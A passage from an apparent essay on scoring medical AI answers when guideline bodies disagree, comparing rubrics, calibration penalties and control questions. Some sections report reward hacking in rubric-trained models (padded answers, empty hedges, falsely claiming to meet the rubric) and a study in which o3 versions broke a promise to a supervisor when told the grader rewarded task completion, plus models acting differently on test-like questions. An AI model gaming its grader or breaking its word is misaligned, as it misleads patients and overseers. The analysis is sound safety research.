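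The two physicians chose the same rating only 52.6 percent of the time. Mehandru and colleagues therefore used a weighted kappa, which penalises a one-step difference less than a reversal from +2 to −2. GPT-5.2 scored 0.68 against the physicians' consensus and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.66. Versions of these models with extended reasoning did no better. When the models ranked the possible diagnoses at the end of a case, GPT-5.2's ranking correlated with the consensus at 0.63, while the two physicians' rankings correlated with each other at 0.77.

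Some, but not all, models showed signs of the earlier overconfidence. Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed its assessment of a diagnosis 418 times, and its extended reasoning version did so 737 times. For GPT-5.2, the count fell slightly, from 354 to 323.

The researchers settled on a consensus, which removed the disagreement that vote-based credit would have kept. Neither study asked a model to describe a disagreement between doctors, so a model could do well on both and still write answers that leave such disagreements out.

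### Matching the spread of expert answers

Another approach asks a model the same question many times and compares the spread of its answers with the spread of the experts'. One simple measure is the overlap between the two:

score = the sum, over all options, of the smaller of the model's share and the experts' share

The mixed panel split 60 percent for an immediate mammogram, 27 percent for talking to a doctor first and 13 percent for waiting. A model that always advises an immediate mammogram scores 0.60, because it overlaps with the panel only on that option. A model that always advises talking to a doctor first would score 0.27, and one that always advises waiting would score 0.13.

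A model can get a perfect score by telling 60 of every 100 women to have a mammogram, 27 to talk to a doctor and 13 to wait, without telling any of them that experts disagree. Chance would decide which advice each woman received, even though their circumstances were identical. The spread of advice across all 100 conversations would be accurate, but each woman would see only her own conversation.

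*AcuityBench* compared repeated answers with physicians' ratings in this way to describe how models behave. The method is sensible for that purpose, but using it as a reward would favour inconsistent advice over honest disclosure.

A model's answers can also vary for reasons unrelated to expert opinion. Warner and colleagues found that Grok 4's score on a test of 100 medical questions varied by 0.11 between runs when they shuffled the order of the answer options, but by only 0.02 when they kept the order fixed. A developer could mistake the extra variation caused by shuffling for uncertainty about medicine.

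A better version would ask the model to estimate, in one answer, what share of doctors would choose each course. The same formula could compare that estimate with a survey. The woman would then learn roughly how doctors are divided. However, this would need a recent survey about a patient like her, and the known surveys on mammograms predate the ACP's 2026 guidance. The survey would also measure what doctors do, which can differ from what their societies recommend.

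### Separate points for each part of a disclosure

The remaining rule marks what the answer tells the woman about the disagreement. A five-point rubric for this question could be:

| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| Says that medical bodies differ on this question | 1 |
| States the USPSTF's position correctly | 1 |
| States the ACP's position correctly | 1 |
| Gives an accurate reason why they differ | 1 |
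| Uses something the woman said to suggest a next step | 1 |

score = points earned ÷ points available

The ignoring answer scores zero. It mentions her age, but its advice would be the same for any woman of 43. The reporting answer scores four points out of five, or 0.8, and the resolving answer scores all five. The empty hedge gets one point for saying that guidelines vary. The misattributed answer also gets one, because it says that the bodies differ but gets both positions wrong and gives no reason.

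That tie is a flaw, because the woman learns very little from the empty hedge but comes away from the misattributed answer with two false beliefs. The rubric therefore also needs a deduction for false statements.

A rubric that only adds points can also reward a model for listing as many options as possible. *Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks*, by the Substack author allenlimd, makes this criticism of a study in *Science* in which an AI scored 89 percent on patient management and physicians scored 34 percent. The rubric had 22 items and no penalty for wrong or unnecessary tests. A doctor who wrote a short, focused plan could not score as high as an AI that listed every option.

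Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models*, measured how answer length affects scores by asking two models for concise, normal and detailed answers to the same cases. Scores rose by about 0.058 for every 1,000 extra characters. Some of this increase probably reflects useful content rather than padding. They also calculated adjusted scores that took off points for answers longer than the median and added points for shorter ones. The adjustment did not change the ranking of ten models on cases built from real laboratory reports, and changed it only a little on simpler cases.

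For the mammography question, the rubric limits this problem because it has only five criteria. Once an answer has named the two bodies, explained the difference and used what the woman said, extra sentences add no points. A rubric that gave a point for every guideline body mentioned would encourage answers that list screening programmes from around the world.

The rubric also depends on who writes the answer key. A writer who sides with the radiologists might accept "the ACP gives too little weight to newer studies" as the reason for the disagreement and reject the ACP's own account. The key should therefore accept each body's stated reasons, as long as the answer attributes them to that body.

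### Benchmarks that link criteria to guideline passages

Two benchmarks from November 2026 make it possible to trace a mark to its source. Zhao and colleagues had physicians write 1,536 questions in Chinese, with 6,411 criteria in total. Every criterion that makes a medical claim links to the passage supporting it, with a record of details such as the issuing body, version, region and patients covered. When a body revises its guideline, the team can find which criteria relied on the old text.

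The main score also includes a safety check:

score = points earned on questions with no safety-critical error ÷ points available on all questions

One serious error removes all the points for that question. A disclosure rubric could use the same rule. If the woman had mentioned a lump in her breast, advice on routine screening would not apply to her. An answer that told her to wait should then score 0, however well it described the dispute between the USPSTF and the ACP.

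All ten models that Zhao and colleagues tested answered more than 97 percent of the guideline recall questions correctly, but they earned between 18 and 45 percent of the points on cases built from laboratory reports. Some of those points were for stating the relevant rule and naming its source, and the models earned only 16.5 percent of these on average. The prompts did not ask for sources, so a model could reach the right conclusion and still lose these points. This suggests that a model may know a guideline well and still not name its source unless a prompt or a reward encourages it.

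When several current guidelines covered the same question, the team compared the patients, conditions and recommendations in each. Independent experts then settled whatever was still ambiguous. This is a good way to find guidelines that only seem to conflict. When guidelines really do disagree, however, the experts would have to choose one side's advice as the criterion before any model answered. Answers would still be scored against a single reference, although the choice of that reference would be better documented.

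The safety check could make this worse because the benchmark's list of serious errors includes recommendations that conflict with key evidence. If the experts had chosen the USPSTF's passage as the key evidence on mammograms, a grader might treat advice to wait as a safety error and also remove the points for accurately disclosing the disagreement. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge a milder version of this problem. Because most of their sources are Chinese, answers that relied on equivalent international guidance may not have received credit.

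Bergamaschi and colleagues handle conflicting guidelines by scoring answers to each regional case against the edition of BMJ Best Practice that matches the patient's location. Without guidance in the prompt, the models scored 11.1 percentage points higher on the American versions of the cases than on the international ones. Giving them the matching edition cut the gap to 5.4 points, and giving them the wrong edition lowered their scores in both regions.

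This works when a patient's location determines which advice applies. It cannot settle the 43-year-old's question, because the USPSTF and the ACP both advise American doctors. The scoring might also penalize an answer that reports the disagreement. Even when the best model had the exact passage it needed, it missed the top mark in 3.8 percent of cases, sometimes because it hedged on or delayed an action that the guidance called for immediately. That penalty is fair when the guidance is settled, but when guidelines disagree, a grader might mistake an accurate account of both positions for hedging or delay.

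Rubric writers can avoid choosing between conflicting passages by using each one only as evidence of what its issuer recommends. The passage from the USPSTF's 2024 statement proves that the USPSTF recommends a mammogram for a woman of 43, not that she should have one. The ACP's 2026 guidance proves what the ACP recommends. A rubric can include a criterion for each recommendation, linked to its own passage, and an answer can meet both.

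### The five answers compared

The table below gives illustrative scores for each answer under all five rules. The scores use the USPSTF as the single reference and the mixed panel of 15 doctors for the votes. The column for matching the spread assumes a model gave the same answer every time. "None" means the answer recommends no course, so it has no score under that rule.

| Answer | Single reference | Any listed body | Expert votes | Matching the spread | Disclosure rubric |
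|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignoring | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.60 | 0 |
| Reporting | None | None | None | None | 0.8 |
| Resolving | 0 | 1 | 0.22 | 0.13 | 1 |
| Empty hedge | 0 | 1 | 0.44 | 0.27 | 0.2 |
| Misattributed positions | None | None | None | None | 0.2 |

The ignoring answer has the highest or joint-highest score under every rule except the disclosure rubric. Only the resolving answer takes account of the woman's fear of false alarms, yet it scores lower than the empty hedge under both methods that use the doctors' votes.

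The resolving answer scores badly partly because it recommends the least popular course. If it had argued well for a mammogram now, it would have matched the ignoring answer's scores in the first four columns. It still would have gained nothing for telling her about the dispute, and a model in training could earn the same reward with one short sentence.

The disclosure rubric has the opposite limitation, because it does little to measure whether the treatment is good. A developer can combine the rules by using single-reference scoring for questions that labellers have classified as settled and the disclosure rubric for those classified as live disagreements. On a live disagreement, an answer can also lose its points if it recommends something that no body on the list of qualified bodies would support.

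### When a resolving answer should score higher

The rubric gives the resolving answer one more point than the reporting answer, for applying the dispute to the woman's own case. That point should depend on whether the advice follows from what she said. Suppose a developer tests three versions of her question, each with a reporting answer and two resolving answers that recommend opposite courses:

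| What the woman says | Reporting | Resolving: mammogram now | Resolving: wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about her preferences | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| A false alarm would upset her badly | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1 |
| She fears a late diagnosis much more than a false alarm | 0.8 | 1 | 0.8 |

If the woman has said nothing about her preferences, an answer that picks a side can't have used them, so it shouldn't score higher than one that reports the disagreement. A rater who gives it the extra point anyway is probably rewarding the option the rater prefers. A developer could also ask the model all three versions of the question and see whether its advice changes. If it recommends a mammogram every time, it is following a default rather than the woman's preferences.

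A reporting answer can earn the same point without recommending a course. It might add, "Your choice depends mainly on how much a false alarm would trouble you compared with finding a cancer late." When she has stated no preference, this is more useful than a recommendation based on a guess and should score higher.

Her preferences cannot settle the factual side of the dispute, so an answer that resolves the disagreement for her should still state the factual uncertainty. An answer that tells her to wait because "screening at your age doesn't save lives" misreports the evidence instead of resolving the disagreement, and should lose the point awarded for explaining why the guideline bodies differ.

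The score should also depend on how much time the patient has to decide. The woman can think about a mammogram for a few weeks at little risk, so an answer that only describes both sides serves her reasonably well. A patient with a possible emergency may not have time to compare two recommendations, so an answer that discloses the disagreement and clearly recommends the safer course should score well above one that only describes both sides.

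If the extra point for application carried most of the weight, raters' disagreements about treatment could again dominate the reward. Zhao and colleagues compared each of three physicians with a reference based on the other two. The kappas ranged from 0.64 to 0.81 on whether an answer stated the right rule and named its source, and from 0.48 to 0.69 on whether it applied the evidence properly to the patient. Few answers met the criteria for naming sources, so these figures are imprecise, but they suggest that raters will agree more about attribution than about application.

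In the five-point rubric, application is worth one point and correct attribution is worth two. A developer could also withhold the application point unless the answer states both positions correctly. Otherwise, a model could make up for misreporting the ACP's position by giving the woman a persuasive reason to ignore it.

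## Preventing empty hedges and invented disagreement

Training pushes a model towards whatever earns points, whether or not it helps the reader. A model could earn a reward for disclosure in at least four ways that help nobody:

| Fault | Example |
|---|---|
| Empty hedge | "Experts hold different views on screening, so this is a personal choice." |
| Invented dispute | To a woman of 60: "Medical bodies disagree about whether women your age need mammograms." |
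| False position | "The American Cancer Society advises waiting until 50." (It recommends starting at 45, with a choice from 40.) |
| Buried advice | A tour of seven national screening programmes, with the suggested next step in the last line |

The five-point rubric for the mammography question would give at least some credit to the empty hedge, the false position and the buried advice. It does not test for invented disputes, because it applies only to a question that is really in dispute.

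### How rubric training rewards bad answers

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* shows how empty hedges could spread. The researchers trained a small model on medical questions with GPT-4o-mini as the grader, and had three stronger models check the grader's verdicts. Early in training, all three rejected 39 percent of the model's newly earned credit. By the end, they rejected 65 percent. With a better grader, the rejected share stayed between 15 and 21 percent.

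The graders made similar mistakes on medical and science questions. In about a third of the wrong verdicts, the criterion had several requirements and the grader accepted an answer that missed one. In another fifth, the answer mentioned the right topic but didn't make the required claim. A grader could make the same mistake by accepting "Guidelines vary on this" when the criterion requires the answer to state the position of the American College of Physicians (ACP).

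A better grader cannot make up for a rubric that leaves out what matters. Even after training with the better grader, judges who used the rubric preferred the trained model on 85.8 percent of medical questions, while judges without the rubric preferred the untrained model on 78.4 percent. The trained model's answers were more complete, but less accurate and much less concise. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* suggests this happened because 90.2 percent of the rubrics' weight went to including something and only 8.6 percent to checking for errors or unwanted content. All five criteria in the mammography rubric also reward including something.

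*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) found a similar problem with buried advice. A model trained on medical rubrics answered "My baby has a fever" with about 10,900 characters. The answer failed both criteria physicians had written for the case, including one requiring that the advice to seek care not get lost in the text. The researchers also edited answers to see how the reward changed. Naming a concrete item without analysing it added 7.3 points, while deleting the most important recommendation subtracted only 0.9.

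Shortening the answers by 42 percent did not restore their quality, so a length limit would probably not be enough. Changing how the points add up worked better. The researchers grouped related criteria, and an answer earned a group's points only if it met every criterion and avoided a fault named for that group, such as delaying urgent care. The score on the physicians' criteria rose from 26.0 to 36.8, still below the untrained model's 54.1.

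The mammography rubric could use the same idea. Its first three points, for saying that the bodies differ and for stating each position correctly, would count only if an answer earned all three. The empty hedge and the answer with swapped positions would then fall from 0.2 to 0, while the reporting answer would keep its 0.8. The deduction for false statements would put the swapped answer below the hedge. A grader should still check each position separately, because graders often accept answers that meet only half of a combined criterion. A program can then combine the verdicts.

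Models can also learn to praise their own answers. In *OPD Before RL* (2026), a model increasingly claimed to have satisfied the rubric even when it had left out the required explanation. The researchers regraded such answers using a grader that had to quote supporting text. For a disclosure, the grader could quote the sentence that gives the ACP's position and compare it with the saved guideline passage, giving no credit for claims such as "This answer presents both sides fairly."

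### When claiming a dispute pays

Suppose a true disclosure earns b points, a false claim of disagreement costs c points, and an answer that mentions no dispute scores zero. If the model puts the probability of a live disagreement at p, the expected score for claiming one is:

expected score = p × b − (1 − p) × c

This is above zero when p × b is greater than (1 − p) × c. Rearranging gives:

claiming a dispute pays when p > c ÷ (b + c)

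With b = 5, the threshold depends on the penalty:

| Penalty for a false claim (c) | Threshold | When claiming a dispute pays |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Whenever there is any chance of one |
| 1 | 0.17 | Even when the model is 80 percent sure that the bodies agree |
| 5 | 0.50 | Only when a dispute is more likely than not |

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) uses the same algebra to discourage guessing. It proposes giving 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know", and a penalty of t ÷ (1 − t) for a mistake, so that answering raises the expected score only when the model's confidence is above t. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) applies a penalty of 4, which puts the threshold at 0.8. With no penalty, guessing always raises the expected score, as does claiming a dispute when c is 0.

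A developer can also choose the threshold first and then set the penalty to match. If disclosure should raise the expected score only when a dispute is more than 75 percent likely to be real, a 5-point reward for disclosing a real dispute needs a 15-point penalty for inventing one. The right threshold depends on how much harm an invented dispute would do compared with an undisclosed one. For childhood vaccines, where false doubt could lead parents to leave a child unprotected, a developer might reasonably choose a high threshold.

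Rewarding plain answers has the same effect as penalizing false claims of disagreement. If a correct answer to a settled question earns s points, and a false claim of disagreement forfeits them, the threshold becomes (c + s) ÷ (b + c + s). With b and s both at 5 and no other penalty, the threshold is 0.5.

None of this works if every training question is contested. The model then never meets a question on which claiming a dispute is wrong, so the penalty never applies, however large it is. Here are the average scores for three habits, with b = 5:

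| Habit | All questions contested | Half settled, c = 0 | Half settled, c = 1 | Half settled, c = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always claim a dispute | 5 | 2.5 | 2 | 0 |
| Never claim one | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Claim one only when it is live | 5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

If every question is contested, a model that always claims a dispute scores as well as one that can tell contested questions from settled ones. Adding settled questions doesn't help unless the model is penalized for claiming a dispute on them. With a penalty of 1 point, always claiming a dispute still earns 2 points on average, and it would lose points only if more than five in six questions were settled. The developer therefore needs both settled questions and a substantial penalty.

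### Settled control questions

A settled control question, one on which the relevant bodies agree, works best when it closely resembles a contested question. If every mammography question in training were contested, a model could learn to report a dispute whenever the word "mammogram" appeared. Chen uses a good pair in the tests of the ME/CFS system. One question is about graded exercise, which is contested, and the other is about pacing, which also concerns how active a patient should be but is settled.

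Here are three pairs for screening, blood pressure and lipids:

| Subject | Contested question | Settled control question |
|---|---|---|
| Screening | A woman of 43 at average risk: should she have regular mammograms? | The same woman at 60: should she have regular mammograms? |
| Blood pressure | A man of 50 at low risk, still at 134/84 after six months of lifestyle changes: should he start a drug? | The same man with confirmed readings of 170/105: should he start a drug? |
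| Lipids | A woman of 62 with treated high blood pressure, scoring 5.5 percent on PREVENT and 9.5 percent on the older calculator: should she start a statin? | The same woman, scoring above 10 percent on PREVENT, the older calculator, QRISK3 and SCORE2: should she start a statin? |

The screening control is well supported because the American College of Physicians and all the other bodies in the earlier mammography table would screen the patient at 60.

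The man's blood pressure readings are above NICE's 160/100, the highest cut-off that applies to him. The American and European heart societies recommend starting drugs at lower readings. For lipids, the USPSTF, NICE, and the American and European societies all recommend offering or starting a statin when the score is above 10 percent. In both cases the agreement comes from comparing cut-offs, so a labeller should save the relevant passages and check them for exceptions before using the question.

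On the contested lipid question, the American societies recommend starting a statin at these scores, while the USPSTF would offer one selectively. The difference is real but narrow, so the question has to state both scores.

All three control questions are about whether to act, because the guideline bodies still disagree about how to act. They differ on how often a woman of 60 should have a mammogram and on how far to lower the man's blood pressure. An answer that describes these differences accurately should not lose points. The penalty should apply only if the answer claims that the bodies disagree about the question the patient asked.

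Models do not necessarily invent disputes without being trained to. *Robust for the Wrong Reasons* (2026) found that when users voiced scepticism about science, none of the three models tested gave falsely balanced answers, and one, a Llama model, asserted the scientific consensus almost three times as often. But those tests did not reward the models for reporting disagreement. *The Table of Media Bias Elements* (2026) observes that false balance in journalism often comes from a wish to be fair by presenting both sides. Rewarding a model for disclosing disagreement could similarly push it towards false balance.

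### Whether a model can judge the odds

The threshold works as intended only if the model estimates p accurately and its answers depend on that estimate. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) points out that a scoring rule provides an incentive but does not ensure that a model knows its true chance of being right.

Whether a model declines to answer can also depend more on how its instructions are worded than on the confidence threshold they set. In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Moon (2026) asked 12 versions of four small open models factual questions and told them to decline if their chance of being correct was below a stated threshold. At a threshold of 75 percent, adding a line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised the average share of questions they declined from 20 to 91 percent. With that line in place, the share fell by 0.8 percentage points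 when the threshold rose from 50 to 90 percent, although a higher threshold should have made them decline more often.

An instruction such as "mention any disagreement between medical bodies" could also raise disclosure on both contested and settled questions. A developer who measured only the contested ones would think the instruction had worked. Larger models may respond better to the odds. Moon describes an earlier test in which four leading models declined more often as the threshold rose, though at thresholds of 75 and 90 percent they still scored worse than if they had declined every question.

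Training can also overshoot. Moon cites work in which models trained with the option of declining ended up declining everything. Similarly, a model trained to disclose disagreement could learn to claim a dispute every time if there were too few controls or the penalty were too small.

Rewarding calibrated uncertainty is a more direct way to improve the estimate. A model is calibrated if, for example, about 70 percent of the claims it calls 70 percent likely are true. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) explains that rewarding only correct answers encourages a model to guess when it is uncertain. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) instead has the model state its confidence with each answer. It combines a reward for correctness with one based on the Brier score, which penalises the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it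 is not.

Applied to guidelines, the model would state a probability q that the question is in dispute:

penalty = (q − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if experts still disagree and 0 if the question is settled. A model that reports a probability of 0.9 in both cases would lose 0.01 points for the 43-year-old woman and 0.81 for the 60-year-old. If the true probability is p and the model reports q, the average penalty is p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q². This is smallest when q equals p, so the model does best by reporting its honest estimate.

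The squaring matters because if the penalty were the plain gap between q and the outcome, a model that thought a dispute 70 percent likely would do best by claiming to be certain of it. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) notes that two recent rewards lack the property that makes honest reporting score best, so they do not necessarily encourage calibration.

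A separate program could then compare q with the developer's threshold and tell the model whether to mention a dispute. Moon tested a similar program for deciding when a model should decline to answer. When Moon applied adjustments derived from one set of questions to another set, the program did worse at the 75 percent threshold than the simple "I abstain" instruction. A program tuned on mammography might likewise misjudge disputes about statins. Even a well-calibrated q gives only the probability of a dispute, so the rubric still has to check which body holds which position.

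### Graders that overlook evasion

A penalty for empty hedges has no effect if the grader does not notice them. *SycoEval-EM* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) simulated emergency consultations in which a patient kept pressing for something the guidelines advised against: opioids for back pain, antibiotics for a viral infection or a CT scan for a low-risk headache. Nineteen models played the doctor, and three grader models classified each conversation by majority vote. One category was avoidance, for a doctor who deflected the request or gave only generic advice.

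Two clinicians sorted 95 of the same conversations. One labelled five (5.3 percent) as avoidance, and the other labelled ten (10.5 percent). The panel of graders labelled none. It also counted more conversations as appropriate refusals than either clinician did, so it may have given some evasive answers credit for handling the request well.

The voting rule was partly to blame. One grader, Gemini 2.5 Flash, labelled 7.4 percent of the conversations as avoidance, which was between the two clinicians' rates. The other two graders never used the label, so they outvoted Gemini every time. For a fault this rare, a developer could have a person review any answer that even one grader flags. In this sample, that would have been seven conversations.

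High agreement on one judgment can hide poor agreement on evasion. The panel agreed almost perfectly with both clinicians on whether the doctor had given in to the patient, with kappas of 0.957 and 0.936. A developer who checked only those figures would have trusted the graders on evasion too. The check should therefore include empty hedges written to test the grader, so that the developer knows how many it should find.

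Graders can also flag disputes that do not exist. In *ConflictScore*, Liu, Halfaker and colleagues (2026) built a tool that splits an answer into separate claims and checks each one against every source document. A claim counts as conflicted if at least one document supports it and another contradicts it. The tool found no conflict in 97.7 percent of the test items that had none. On contentious questions, where an invented dispute would be most plausible, the figure was only 83.5 percent. Some of these errors may lie in the answer key, since faulty labels caused 28 of the 50 errors that the researchers reviewed across the whole test.

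*ConflictScore* gives better scores to answers with fewer conflicted claims. This discourages one-sided statements, but an empty hedge like "guidelines vary" could also score very well because no guideline contradicts it. The metric would also need to check whether the answer names the guideline bodies and their positions.

### Models that aim at the grader

Using careful graders and control questions with settled answers assumes that a model that scores well has learned to tell disputed questions from settled ones. It might instead have learned to work out what its grader will reward, which researchers call reward-seeking.

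Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested for reward-seeking in versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of a training run that included no safety training. They trained one copy of each version on invented documents in which the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and a second copy on documents in which these preferences were swapped. They then gave each copy a coding task in which it had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool but could finish only by using it.

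| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader was said to reward finishing | Broke it when the grader was said to reward honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points, so the later version's honesty depended far more on what it had learned about the grader. This shows that training can strengthen that dependence as a side effect. The experiments mostly involved coding, and o3 is an old model, so the figures do not show how a current chatbot would handle medical questions.

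A reward-seeking model could learn to disclose disputes only when a question looks like a test. Test questions about guidelines tend to give the patient's age, risk and symptoms in full sentences, so the model might not mention the ACP to someone who types "im 43 do i need a mammogram". A developer can check for this by asking each question in both styles and by keeping some topics out of training.

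More varied training questions may not remove the habit. Højmark and colleagues warn that a model which correctly guesses what the grader rewards will score as well as one that does what its developers intend, so training cannot distinguish the two. Control questions with settled answers make it harder to earn points by claiming disputes everywhere, but they cannot show why a model answers correctly. A developer would also need to check samples of ordinary conversations in which nothing suggests a test.

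### Keeping the answer key current

A true disclosure can become false when a medical body changes its advice. The answer key therefore needs a dated table of positions, such as this one:

| Body | Patient and decision | Position | Date | Reason to check again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| USPSTF | Mammogram at 43 | Recommends one every two years | April 2024 | Half of the panel's members are new |
| American College of Physicians | Mammogram at 43 | Advises a discussion first | April 2026 | Any new guidance |
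| American heart societies | Statin at 5.5% on PREVENT | Start at least a moderate-intensity one | March 2026 | Summaries describe the 5% threshold differently |
| USPSTF | Statin at 9.5% on the older calculator | Offer selectively | 2022 | A move to the newer calculator |

Each row should link to a saved copy of the passage. One named person should be responsible for the table, check it on a fixed schedule and record the date of the latest check. A second person should confirm any change, because a wrong entry would affect every answer on that topic.

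Two updates in spring 2026 show why the owner has to read a new document before changing any marks. The ACP's April guidance reaffirmed its 2019 recommendation to begin screening at 50, according to NEJM Clinician. The owner would have had to replace the source and its date, but answers that gave the right starting age would have kept their marks.

The new American cholesterol guideline, published in March, changed how answers should be marked. For a woman with a score of 8 percent on the older calculator, the advice typically went from starting a statin to only considering one. If a model reported the older advice in January 2026, its answer was correct at the time. The developer should keep the original mark in the historical record but rescore the answer with the new key before training on it.

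A guideline change can also end a dispute. If the USPSTF went back to leaving the decision to women in their forties, its disagreement with the ACP over the 43-year-old would largely disappear, though the radiology societies would still disagree with both. An answer that the developer had rewarded for reporting the disagreement between the USPSTF and the ACP would then describe a dispute that had largely ended.

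After the table changes, a model trained on rewards based on it may keep repeating the old position until the developer retrains it or gives it the current guideline to read. Chen's system, by contrast, reads its list of disputes each time it answers, so an edit takes effect without retraining. After each change, the developer should test the deployed model on the affected questions and their controls.
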